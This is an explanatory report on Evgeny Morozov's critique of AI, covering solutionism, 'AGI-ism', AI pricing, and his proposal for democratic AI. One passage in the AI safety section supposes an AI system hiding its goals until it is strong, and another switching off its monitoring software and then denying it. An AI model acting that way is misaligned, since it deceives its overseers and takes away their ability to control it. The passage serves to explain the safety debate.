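# Evgeny Morozov on AI: technological solutionism and the call for democratic alternatives

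## From solutionism to "AGI-ism": the argument up to 2023 and its quarrel with AI safety

Evgeny Morozov is a Belarusian-born writer and historian of technology. His first book, *The Net Delusion* (2011), attacked the belief that the internet would undo dictatorships. His second, *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), attacked what he called solutionism, the wider habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones with a ready, usually commercial, fix. Since 2023 he has applied the same critique to artificial intelligence, first in an essay for the New York Times and then in "The AI We Deserve" (2024), which adds a history of the field and a proposal for a different kind of AI. He argues, roughly, that the firms and doctrines behind AI are a greater danger than rebellious machines, and that democratic societies could ask for something better.

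### Solutionism and the parking meter

Morozov borrowed the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning, where it had come to mean an "unhealthy preoccupation with sexy, monumental, and narrow-minded solutions" to messy problems. The definition appears in *The Imperfectionist*, The New Atlantis's long review of the 2013 book. Morozov describes a solutionist as someone who never asks whether what he wants to fix is a problem, and who rarely examines the values built into his fix.

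The book gives the example of "smart" parking meters in Santa Monica, California. Their sensors detect when a car leaves, and the meters then erase any remaining time so that the next driver cannot use it. The sensors also prevent drivers from paying to stay past the time limit. This makes parking more efficient in the economic sense, but Morozov argues that somebody chose that sense of efficiency and could have chosen another. A meter could instead prompt the departing driver to choose between leaving her spare minutes to a stranger and giving them up to the city, and she might then think about who pays for parking and why.

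Solutionism is related to an older and better-regarded idea, the "technological fix". The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term in 1965, according to the historian Johnston (2018) in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, and he meant it as praise. Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, and that a good device makes the persuasion unnecessary. He preferred the intrauterine device to a pill that women must remember every day, and desalinating seawater to urging Californians to use less water on their lawns. But he conceded that such fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, and that technology "will never replace social engineering", though it could buy time.

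Weinberg argued openly for a trade-off whose drawbacks he could list, and he was asking government laboratories to make it. Solutionism, in Morozov's account, is what remains when a firm is selling the fix and nobody mentions the trade-off any more. The two overlap somewhat. Weinberg remarked in passing that people would hardly have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it. Morozov made a similar point 47 years later when he complained about solutions in search of problems, but it did not bother Weinberg.

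The reviewer for The New Atlantis enjoyed Morozov's criticism of solutionism but doubted his alternative. Morozov writes that "we" must learn to judge between technological fixes, and that what companies do depends partly on what their users tell them. The reviewer asked who this "we" is and how it tells Google or Facebook anything. Customer revolts at Facebook flare up and subside. The parking meter example adds to the difficulty, because Morozov's alternative meter is also a gadget for improving people, designed by someone who has already decided what improvement is. The objection is serious. In the book, Morozov answers that such decisions might be made through the slow give-and-take of democratic politics, but he doesn't explain how anyone would get them there. In his essay on AI ten years later, he was much more specific about the opponent but only slightly more specific about who "we"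 are.

### AGI-ism and its three biases

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed it. Morozov's reply, "The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence", ran in the New York Times on 30 June. Sánchez (2023) summarizes the argument step by step in Spanish, under the same title. Walter Donway, a free-market writer who thoroughly disliked the essay, quotes much of the original English in a reply on Econlib.

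In the essay, Morozov criticizes a belief he calls AGI-ism. AGI-ists believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, is inevitable and will be good for everyone once somebody has made it safe. A person can sign a warning about extinction from AI and still be an AGI-ist, because the warning also assumes that AGI is coming.

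*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of two corporate essays about AGI, found that both contain the talk of inevitability Morozov describes. The essay by Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, traces a path from melted sand to computer chips to AI as though nobody had made a choice along the way.

Morozov traces the belief to neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets and private firms should organise as much of social life as possible. Margaret Thatcher said that there was no alternative to the market, and he argues that AGI-ists now say the same about AGI. He says neoliberalism had lost some of its standing after the 2008 financial crisis and the rise of Donald Trump, and that AGI-ism gave it new support and shares three of its biases.

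The market bias is the assumption that private firms do things better than public bodies. His example is Uber, which offered very cheap rides while investors covered its losses, and planned to make money by replacing its drivers with driverless cars. The cars did not come in time, the investors wanted a return, and fares went up. People who had come to rely on Uber lost what had seemed a cheap alternative to public transport. Driverless taxis now operate commercially in several American cities, so that part of the story is out of date. The part about prices is what matters for AI, and it can be checked.

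Morozov uses "adaptation bias" to mean a preference for helping people cope with bad conditions over changing them. A scheme in Chicago rewarded subway passengers for travelling outside the rush hour. It eased the crowding, but in Morozov's view it also let the city delay paying for repairs to a decaying system. He says much the same of apps that count calories or steps, which are sometimes useful but don't address why a city has nowhere pleasant to walk. Weinberg would have replied that the scheme gave the city time. Whether that is a defence depends on what Chicago did with the time, and Morozov treats the answer as obvious.

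The efficiency bias ranks efficiency above social concerns such as justice. Morozov argues that AGI in a hospital will behave like the most ruthless of consultants, because it learns from the data of hospitals that have already become profit centres. It could not learn the point of the Hippocratic oath from those records.

This is a weak claim about what an AI system can represent, because language models learn from an enormous range of human writing, including the oath and centuries of argument about it. Morozov has a stronger case if he means the instructions a system is given. An administrator under pressure to cut costs will ask the system to cut costs, and its knowledge of the Hippocratic oath will not make much difference.

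The three biases rest on an idea about intelligence. Morozov says the AGI lobby wants to copy the intelligence of individuals and forgets that people become intelligent through schools, libraries, laws and one another. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AGI, partly supports him. It finds that definitions of AGI differ on whether intelligence belongs to individuals, so the individualism he describes is common in the field but not universal.

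Donway's main objection, on Econlib, is that the essay uses AI as an occasion to attack capitalism. He adds that a few disappointments from the past decade or two are a poor sample for judging markets that have fed, housed and transported whole nations. Morozov could readily accept the first point, since his central claim is that AGI as it actually exists is a capitalist project. But if the biases come from the owners, an AGI with different owners might not have them, and Morozov says little in the essay about why that AGI would also be a mistake.

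### Two Manhattan Projects

His treatment of a proposal circulating that spring shows the gap. Samuel Hammond had called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and he set out the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The American government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. The riskiest training runs could take place only in secure, government-owned data centres cut off from outside networks. Hammond compared the cost to that of the original project, about $24 billion in today's money, which he called pocket change for Washington.

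Morozov rejects the idea because it takes AGI as given. The state would spend its money and talent on making AGI safe without asking whether anyone should build it. He would prefer a Manhattan Project for culture and education. If institutions make people intelligent, funding them is the direct way to get more intelligence. He warns that neglected institutions may become "mere data training sets for A.G.I. start-ups".

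Morozov is right that Hammond assumes AGI is inevitable. Hammond writes that "AGI is coming whether we like it or not". But his piece for the Foundation for American Innovation is an odd fit for neoliberalism, since it has the state coercing the leading firms and building its own computing capacity, partly as a hedge against "runaway corporate power". Market bias is hard to find in it, so Morozov's case against it has to rest on inevitability alone. Hammond argues that stopping AGI would take a worldwide crackdown on research, which he thinks implausible, and calling his view ideological does not answer that argument. Anyone who says there is an alternative has to explain how a country would take it while its rivals did not. The budget does not force a choice either, because a government that can easily find $24 billion can pay for libraries as well.

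Morozov's suspicion of the Manhattan Project metaphor has held up better than his argument against the plan. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that by March 2025 members of Congress were weighing a Manhattan-style push to reach superintelligence before rival countries, and technology leaders were warning against it. The state's mobilisation had become a race, and its name no longer mentioned safety.

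### What the argument does to the case for AI safety

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Morozov's argument against its priorities assumes that this work succeeds. He says the safest AGI would still be the product of firms that must make a profit, and that it would entrench the three biases. He could be right about all of this and an unsafe AGI might kill people, because nothing in his argument covers what happens if the safety work fails.

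Morozov partly concedes this. In the closing lines that Econlib quotes, he writes that AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat", but that AGI-ism already is one. The people who signed the statement in May were warning of human extinction, whereas the threat Morozov sees in AGI-ism is the gradual weakening of public life, which is bad but which a later government could in principle reverse.

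The case for AI safety starts from ignorance about how to control AI systems and does not depend on enthusiasm for markets. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) said that engineers grow these systems more than they build them, and that "none of us have any idea" how to make one respect a society's values or how to be sure that it is safe. Such a system might pursue a goal of its own, hide this while it is weak, and act once it is strong. Hammond wanted his sealed data centres so that researchers could safely look for deception and power-seeking. Suppose an AI system took a routine instruction as permission to switch off its monitoring software, then denied having done so. This failure would be far less serious than extinction, but the argument about Uber's fares does not address it.

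Morozov's argument works as an objection to AI safety only if worrying about rogue machines crowds out worrying about power and money. There is some evidence that it does. Hammond ends by regretting that civilisation might perish because people were busy with "algorithmic bias and waning music royalties", and anyone who has spent years on algorithmic bias will read that line much as Morozov does. But establishing the claim would require facts about attention and budgets, and the essay offers an analogy with neoliberalism instead.

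The premise looks even weaker beside a later paper from within AI safety. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also locate the danger in economic and political institutions. (The comparison is this report's own. Morozov wrote a year and a half before the paper came out, and it does not cite him.) They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because these systems depend on people. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and a state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them that a state funded by oil lacks.

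If AI does the work instead, firms and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that do not, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and the state has less reason to listen to people. This can happen even if every system does exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

Some of this resembles Morozov's own argument. He predicted that the pursuit of AGI would leave a society with fewer institutions that make people intelligent, and the paper describes one way that could happen. It uses the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for the tendency of firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect a machine to take them over, which then makes the machine more necessary.

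Morozov expects AGI to fall short of its promises, while Kulveit and colleagues fear AI so capable that everyone will have to use it. They blame competition in general, between states as much as between firms, so a country that abandoned neoliberalism would still face pressure from other countries. They also doubt that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve the problem, because citizens would come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Morozov puts his hopes in public institutions, but his 2023 essay doesn't address the possibility that those institutions might stop serving the public.

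Morozov could fairly reply that such gradual scenarios take uninterrupted technical progress for granted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes them on this ground, and its objection is close to what he said about AGI-ism. Morozov and this part of the safety field therefore agree more about where the danger lies than his essay allows. Their main disagreement is over whether the technology is coming regardless.

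### The price forecast

The essay's most testable prediction is that AI firms will follow Uber's example. They would first push heavily subsidised services on everyone, including public bodies, and then charge dependent users far more, because investors will eventually need their money back. In 2023, OpenAI was already considering raising another $100 billion, Sánchez notes, and one estimate put the cost of running ChatGPT at $700,000 a day.

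The expected subsidy came in 2025. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* offered the business version of ChatGPT to the whole federal executive branch for $1 per agency for a year. The earlier contract price was $191 per user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Google and Anthropic made similar deals with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, and Google's price was 47 cents. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, observed that the barrier to entry had almost disappeared, "by design".

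After the introductory year ended, OpenAI moved from the flat fee to usage-based charges in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). GSA announced that the new terms give agencies 50% off for 27 months. Anthropic made the same switch in October, with no minimum purchase and 40% off its prices per token, the small unit of text AI firms use to measure usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its arrangement again in November, after the 47-cent offer had lapsed (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

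An agency that paid OpenAI a dollar for the year now pays more with every question its staff ask, so events have followed the order Morozov described. It is less clear how steeply the price has risen. Charging half price for more than two years puts little pressure on agencies, and the fair comparison is with the old price of $191 per user, which a light user's charges may never reach.

Outside government, the evidence is mixed. In June 2026, Morales (2026) reported in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* that the use a $200 ChatGPT subscription allows could cost as much as $14,000 at the rates OpenAI charges developers. Those rates include a margin, so the seventyfold gap overstates the subsidy, but it is hard to deny that there is one. *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 that same month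 and that OpenAI was considering cuts too. Light users were getting a better deal, while heavy users were facing the real price.

The best evidence against the Uber analogy is Morales's finding that heavy users facing higher bills turned to Chinese and open-source models. Donway had argued that no AI firm can force its product on anyone, and he looks right about companies that can change suppliers. But Morozov was worried about public services, and a government department that has rebuilt its procedures around one supplier, and may not be free to use a Chinese model, is in a weaker position. Today's cheap subscriptions cannot refute his forecast either, because it has no date and he can always say that the subsidy has not ended yet. A fairer test will come at the end of 2028, when the 27 months are up and OpenAI sets a price for agencies that have had three years to get used to its product.

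## "The AI We Deserve" (2024): a history of AI and a proposal

In 2023 Morozov named an opponent and made a forecast, but he said little about what he wanted in place of AGI. He tried to describe an alternative in "The AI We Deserve" (2024), a long essay for Boston Review. He looked for it mostly in the past, first in the early decades of AI research and then in Chile and Argentina in the 1970s.

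### Realists, refuseniks and a lost alternative

Morozov sorts AI's critics into two camps. Realists think that AI is here to stay and that its value depends on how people use it, so they ask for transparency, open-source models or public versions of commercial services. Refuseniks trace AI to Cold War computing and consider it colonialist, racist and even eugenicist at the root. To them, democratising it would be like trying to turn a British gentlemen's club into a proletarian library. Morozov thinks both camps mistakenly assume that the AI that exists is the only AI there could have been.

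He adds in passing that many refuseniks used to be "futilitarians", who enjoyed explaining why AI would never work. Generative AI embarrassed them, and those who remain now "train their sights on" killer robots and AGI. The phrase could mean that they fear these things or that they scoff at them. If Morozov means fear, he groups AI safety researchers with people who thought AI was a dead end, which is odd, because people who expect a technology to fail have no reason to fear it. This is the essay's only mention of AGI. His 2023 argument did not refute the case for AI safety, and he does not return to that case here.

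Morozov asks what kind of computing might have emerged if computer scientists had been shielded from the Cold War. He calls the question utopian and wants to use the answer as a standard for judging the AI we have.

### A field organised around goals

Morozov claims that the founders of AI took intelligence to mean reaching a fixed goal. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver in 1957 with support from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. The program used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal, chooses an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeats this until no difference remains. This works only if the goal is clear and the rules don't change. The Perceptron, an early neural network, learned from examples instead, but it also needed a goal, and one intended use was finding enemy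 positions in satellite images.

Morozov attributes this to the Efficiency Lobby, his name for the military, corporate and state bureaucracies that wanted AI for control and productivity. The early programs reasoned much like the clerks those bureaucracies employed, and he doubts this was a coincidence. Simon had tried to found a science of public administration before he turned to a science of intelligence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later recalled with satisfaction that the founders never had to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and psychologists to fund them. The Defense Department took an interest, and the scientific establishment was "only minimally, if at all, consulted".

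Morozov argues that even people who broke with AI kept some of the field's assumptions. In the 1980s Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, gave up imitating human intelligence and set out to support it. With Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, he created the Coordinator, office software in which employees labelled each message as a request, a promise or an order, so that everyone could keep track of it. Critics said that it tightened managers' control, a charge Winograd has since answered. Morozov objects that its design still rested on the assumption that people knew their goals and only needed help reaching them.

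McCarthy's remark is the best evidence because he approved of the arrangement. It shows who paid and whom the founders bypassed, but not that different funders would have produced a different science. Programmers need some way to tell whether a program works, and a fixed goal is the simplest one, whoever pays. Morozov also quotes an AI researcher who wrote in 1997 that if the field served the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master", and asks why so little subversive work came out of it if that was true. But if researchers were free and still chose fixed goals, the Cold War seems less likely to be the cause.

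Morozov also does not show that a rival tradition ever existed inside the field. He writes that there was no Humanity Lobby to ask for anything else. Haymarket Books (2025), which sells the essay and its responses as the book *AI Futures*, claims more, advertising a radically different way of thinking about AI that "once flourished".

Morozov acknowledges that his history fits today's models less well than older ones. Engineers train a language model for a fixed goal, predicting text, but people can use it for any purpose or none. Since he wrote the essay, though, the industry has moved some way back towards building AI for specific goals. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models partly by the length of the tasks they can complete, a measure that would have suited the Efficiency Lobby. The best closed models can handle work that would take a person 8 to 12 hours.

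### The stone and the spearhead

Morozov takes his other idea of intelligence from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941 while installing a transmitter for the US Army. In *Eolithism and Design*, an essay not published until 1953, Storm contrasted two ways of making things. In design, the maker knows what he wants. He chooses a uniform material whose properties he understands, works out on paper how to support the structure from the top down, and then builds it from the ground up.

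Storm called the other way eolithism, after stones that archaeologists once took for primitive tools. A man strolls through a field of stones, well fed and thinking about nothing much, and notices one that might do as a spearhead. "That instant the project of the spear originates", Storm writes. He had no plan for a spear until he saw the stone, and if he spoils it in the shaping, he will find some other use for it. Children play like this. A child sees a pointed board and decides to make a boat, and if the boat goes wrong, he turns it into an aeroplane. An ingenious child usually turns dull when given proper lumber and a plan to follow.

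Morozov sees this as the opposite of instrumental reason, which is choosing the best means to a goal that is already fixed, because here people discover the goal through the means.

Storm favoured eolithism less strongly than Morozov suggests. He conceded that design, where people can get it, produces a better and more elegant article, and he called the junkman's improvisations "pitiful approximations". He also thought that mass production pushes people back into eolithism. In his example, a man who wants a twenty-gallon tank finds that the shops stock only ten-gallon tanks, which hold enough petrol for a car trip, and thirty-gallon tanks, which hold enough water for a family's Saturday baths, so he makes do with something meant for another purpose. Morozov writes of a yearning for the improvised and the home-made, but Storm was often describing people who improvised because they had no choice.

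### Ecological reason and the inkblot

Morozov uses the term "ecological reason" for open-ended intelligence in which goals emerge and change through dealings with things and people. He says that machines cannot exercise it, for logical reasons that better engineering will not overcome. He compares expecting this of a machine to giving it a Rorschach test, in which a psychologist asks what someone sees in an inkblot. A machine trained on many human answers will produce an answer, but it will be hollow because the machine lacks the socialisation that would give its interpretation meaning.

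Morozov's argument assumes that learning from human writing does not count as being socialised. Perhaps it doesn't, but that is a fact about how engineers make machines at present, and it cannot make the whole idea incoherent. The argument would not apply to a robot raised among people.

He also assumes that ecological reason lies in what an activity means to the person doing it, and not only in its result. This fits the Rorschach test, since an inkblot has no right answer and the test is pointless without a person behind the reply. It fits the stones less well, because a stone either makes a decent spearhead or doesn't. If a chatbot looked at a photograph of the stonefield and found a good stone that everyone had missed, the hunter would have his spear whether or not the chatbot experienced anything.

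A narrower claim still holds: a machine may be very good at suggesting goals, but the people who will live with a goal have to decide whether they want it. This is enough for Morozov because he goes on to ask whether AI can help people exercise ecological reason, and he is cautiously hopeful that it can.

### Sixty stories in fifteen minutes

Morozov's evidence is a language-learning app he made, though he cannot program. A feature in one AI service made him wonder whether he could link it to two others, and ChatGPT wrote the code in less than an afternoon. The app generates short stories around the words he keeps forgetting, along with native-speaker audio. In fifteen minutes he had sixty stories in six languages and hours of audio. He counts this as partly eolithic because he had not set out to solve a problem, but had noticed a feature and used ChatGPT to find out what he could do with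 it.

He then lists the app's faults. The service that turns text into speech charges $99 a month, as if someone had "privatized the stonefield" and put up an entrance gate. The app serves a single learner, like a car on a route where a train might do. Other learners could reuse many of his sentences, which would save the energy of generating them again. But OpenAI charges for each query, even when the answer is only that London is the capital of the UK, and has no reason to encourage reuse.

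Morozov then argues that generative AI carries the ethos of the market. He compares a language model to a trader, since both rely on past patterns and can go wrong in new situations. (Frank Rosenblatt, who created the Perceptron, cited the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek approvingly.) Morozov also argues that firms that earn money from queries treat users as separate consumers, and that users start to behave like entrepreneurs looking for an advantage. He adds that the market was already a general-purpose problem solver, since anyone who wanted a shopping list rewritten as a Shakespearean sonnet could have paid somebody to do it. He concludes that trusting corporate AI with large social problems amounts to trusting the market, which often fails at them.

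The likeness to a market adds nothing to this argument, since a public library could run the same model on the same statistics without becoming a market. The business model matters more, but a firm's incentive depends on how it charges. A firm that charges by the query wants more queries, whereas one that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for every extra one. Firms also avoid repeating work when that saves computing. Willison (2026) mentions in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has a separate price for input its system has already processed. Still, none of this gives a second learner the story that the first one paid for. Morozov is right that no AI company has much reason to build a shared library of stories.

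### Who owns the stonefield?

The cost of entry has fallen considerably. Willison gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's price as $10 per million output tokens, so sixty stories of a thousand tokens each would cost 60 cents, plus the cost of any reasoning tokens. Morozov may also be able to avoid the $99 for audio. Mac users can now generate realistic speech on their own computers without a subscription, as Agarwal (2026) reported for the technology site Digital Trends. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) tracks a fast-growing supply of open speech models, many of them multilingual, though Morozov would have to check how well they speak his six languages.

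Anyone with the hardware can also download models close to the best. These models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that other people can run and modify the models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. Models close to the best were already available to download when Morozov wrote. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind on its release in July 2024.

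Hardware is another constraint. Mozilla reports that the best model that runs on one server scores ten points below the leading model on a widely used index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three points below it.

Nearly all the best open-weight models, however, come from companies. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as typical publishers and notes that some licences carry conditions. Businesses that sell access to Kimi K3, for instance, need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders can use these models but cannot recreate them from scratch.

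The companies have commercial reasons for giving models away. Moonshot stopped accepting subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights could spread the model on other people's machines, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Companies can also stop giving models away. In October, the French firm Mistral released a voice model, Voxtral 3, that can't be downloaded, unlike all earlier Voxtral models, according to Bartlett (2026) in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*.

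Control over the supply of models does shift. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion model downloads, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their dominance to unaffiliated developers, community organisations and Chinese industry. It also found signs of a new concentration around DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models.

Morozov exaggerated the cost of entry, but he had a point about ownership. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but a few companies decide which models will be available next year. Storm described a similar situation. In an industrial society, he wrote, the natural eoliths have run out, and the tinkerer has to adapt what people "closer to the top than he" have discarded.

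### What ran in Santiago

Morozov's examples of countries that tried something else are from the early 1970s. Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile was nationalising industry and wanted workers to help manage it. Flores commissioned Project Cybersyn for this purpose, and the British management theorist Stafford Beer led the design. Workers would study charts in a futuristic Operations Room and weigh alternatives for their company, their industry or the nation.

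In Argentina, the Bariloche Foundation used computers to contest the assumptions of reports such as *The Limits to Growth* (1972), especially the idea that poor countries must make sacrifices to save rich ones. The scientist Oscar Varsavsky developed what he called "numerical experimentation". Modernisation theorists used computers to project a single path of progress, but Varsavsky wanted to model several "styles" of development, among them "hippie", "authoritarian", "company-centric", "creative" and "people-centric". Citizens could then compare their costs and consequences and choose among them.

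Morozov describes what Cybersyn was meant to do, but what it did was far more modest. Eden Medina, the project's main historian, describes its four parts in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006): a network of telex machines linking factories to the government, software that looked for anomalies in production figures, an economic simulator, and the Operations Room. The government regularly used only the telex network. Medina writes that the simulator never got past the experimental stage and the room never became operational. Engineers had instructions to work with committees of workers when they modelled a factory, but they often condescended to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never learned that the system existed.

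The telexes proved useful. During a strike in October 1972 they carried about 2,000 messages a day, and one official credited them with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers. Medina calls the network vital to the government's survival. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is less impressed in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on her later book about the project. He observes that the government could have sent the same messages by telegram, and that the strike ended in a political compromise that brought generals into the cabinet. He adds that the screens in the Operations Room showed slides that designers had drawn by hand. He thinks that if Cybersyn had survived, it would have become a pioneering dashboard, useful to whoever had the power to act on it.

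Morozov made a nine-episode podcast about this history, *The Santiago Boys*, which he discussed with Jacobin in *Evgeny Morozov: We Need a Nonmarket Modernist Project*. A military coup ended Cybersyn after less than two years, so nobody can say what the finished system would have done. Even as planned, though, it is an awkward example of ecological reason. The software raised an alarm when a figure left its permitted range, much as a thermostat responds to a cold room, and Morozov himself writes that the project was meant to promote "instrumental and technological reason". Varsavsky's models fit the idea better because their purpose was to let people choose between ends, but Morozov gives no example of citizens using them to do so.

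Morozov draws a lesson from the order in which the Latin Americans in these cases posed the problem, first politically and then technologically. He contrasts them with American admirers of Storm's essay such as Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab with corporate and Pentagon money. Morozov says Negroponte's playful ideas ended up as selling points for gadgets.

Chile's experience only partly supports this. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems, so the politics around such a tool clearly matters. But Chile had favourable politics. Allende had asked for a system that was "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic", and one member of the team still concluded that people accepted the work only insofar as it served "a more effective traditional management". Critics later said much the same of the Coordinator,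 which Flores was also behind.

### The proposal

Morozov wants to redirect generative AI towards "public, solidarity-based, and socialized" infrastructure. He reasons that there must be thousands of half-finished programs like his language app, and that people could combine them into something that serves learners together instead of one at a time. He also proposes a research programme on ecological reason that extends beyond language models, in which researchers would study what technology can do for people once they stop treating them as "fleshy thermostats". He writes that democratic AI "requires actual democracy", and argues that these plans need a radical political project at the national or even regional level, because otherwise nobody will have the resources to stand up to the Efficiency Lobby.

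Morozov names no institution that would own the infrastructure, so the question The New Atlantis put to him in 2013, about who "we" are, is still open. The research programme is the most original part of the proposal and the least developed. Morozov wants its researchers to stop setting goals in advance, but without such goals they would find it hard to show their funders progress.

The infrastructure is easier to picture. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on the tools around the models rather than their capability. Developers complained about hosting, maintenance and a lack of specialised support, all problems that a public service could address. In Switzerland, a public consortium has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training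 code. It did not need a radical political project first, though Morozov could fairly say that one open model does not weaken the Efficiency Lobby.

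## Eight responses to the essay and Morozov's answer

Boston Review published the essay with eight responses by ten people, followed by Morozov's reply. Nearly all the respondents shared his dislike of the companies that run AI, but they were less sure that he had identified the cause of the problem or a solution to it.

### Goals, play and care

In *Trust Issues in AI*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders accept Morozov's attack on corporate control but see nothing wrong with solving problems. They point out that Morozov used his app with an explicit goal, to learn languages.

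Winograd, whose office software Morozov had criticised, complains that the essay offers a choice between efficiency and play but leaves out care. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Bureaucracies don't either, he says, because they are designed to keep human judgement out of decisions, even when a person's life depends on the result. He doubts that playful machines would be an improvement if they cared as little as efficient ones.

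Morozov replies that they have misread him. Storm's stroller does not set out to find stones, but a stone can suggest a spear to him because his culture and history have already given him long-term projects and problems. Morozov agrees that care is not a kind of intelligence, but says it is inseparable from how people respond to the moral, political or aesthetic "prompts to care" that the world presents to them.

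The reply makes ecological reason more believable but less distinctive. Morozov had written in the essay that eolithism has "no fixed goals to pursue". If it has goals after all, it differs from instrumental reason mainly in letting them change. Most people who solve problems sometimes change their minds about what the problem is, so Schneier and Sanders could accept this without changing their approach.

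Winograd's response also weakens Morozov's case against the Coordinator. Winograd concedes that its sellers promised efficiency, but says that he and Flores built it around commitment and wanted colleagues to be explicit about what they were promising one another. Morozov had faulted the software for assuming that people knew their goals, but a promise is a goal that two people can renegotiate. Morozov doesn't return to the subject in his reply.

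Winograd has not changed his view. In *What's up with AI*, a talk to the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) put care alongside ten more familiar candidates for the difference between humans and computers, such as consciousness and understanding. His slides quote a parent's account of Grem, a cuddly chatbot that told a four-year-old "I love you too!" The girl announced at bedtime that Grem would live with the family for ever. By Morozov's definition, the toy is a very effective prompt to care, so Morozov needs some way to tell good prompts from bad ones.

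The musician Brian Eno is closer to Morozov, who quotes him approvingly on play. Eno has tried AI programs that write songs and make pictures, and soon found them tedious, "like getting the postcard instead of the holiday". He says part of the joy of art is having made it. This counts somewhat against Morozov's sixty stories in fifteen minutes, although Morozov wanted to learn German, not write fiction. Years ago, Eno got better results from much cruder programs that shuffled material at random, perhaps because they left most of the work to him.

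Some respondents also give examples that the essay lacked of people who built or studied machines in another spirit. Winograd describes Musicolour, which the cybernetician Gordon Pask built with Robin McKinnon-Wood in 1953. It turned a musician's playing into a visual display and learned from the exchange, so that performer and machine influenced each other. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They name Lucy Suchman, who worked at the company laboratory Xerox PARC and studied how people deal with machines in a messy world. Morozov replies that playful AI is not what he is advocating, though he might have welcomed Musicolour as evidence that another path existed.

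### Captured by companies, or made by them

Schneier and Sanders doubt that the Cold War explains much about AI today. They argue that the internet also began as a military project and that its origin is now a historical curiosity. Military funders lost interest in AI more than once because it did not work, and venture capitalists and large companies shaped the AI that works today. If they are right, AI would have much the same owners now even if computer scientists had been shielded from the Cold War.

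West and Kak also put the turning point later than Morozov does, in 2012, when a paper on a neural network called AlexNet set off the rush into deep learning. Deep learning needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, and a few companies had both. West and Kak conclude that these companies constituted the field of AI rather than merely taking it over.

This differs in an important way from Schneier and Sanders's view that business captured a creative global field. If companies captured AI, a public body can use the same methods for better ends. If the methods instead grew up around what the companies had, a public body that copies them may end up chasing size as well.

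Eno says his misgivings are less about the technology than about who owns it and what they want from it. He blames the state of social media on the goal to "maximize engagement", which he considers a euphemism for maximising profit, and he expects the same to happen with AI.

### Public AI and its record

Schneier and Sanders propose public AI, meaning models that governments or civil society build and run for public purposes. They argue that nobody would give important work to an untrustworthy assistant, yet a handful of companies decide in secret what data their models learn from and which questions the models may answer. Even Meta, which gives its Llama models away, would not disclose the training data. They cite two better examples, BLOOM, which the research collaboration BigScience built in 2022 with openly licensed data and public computing, and SEA-LION, the Singapore government's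 model for South-East Asian languages.

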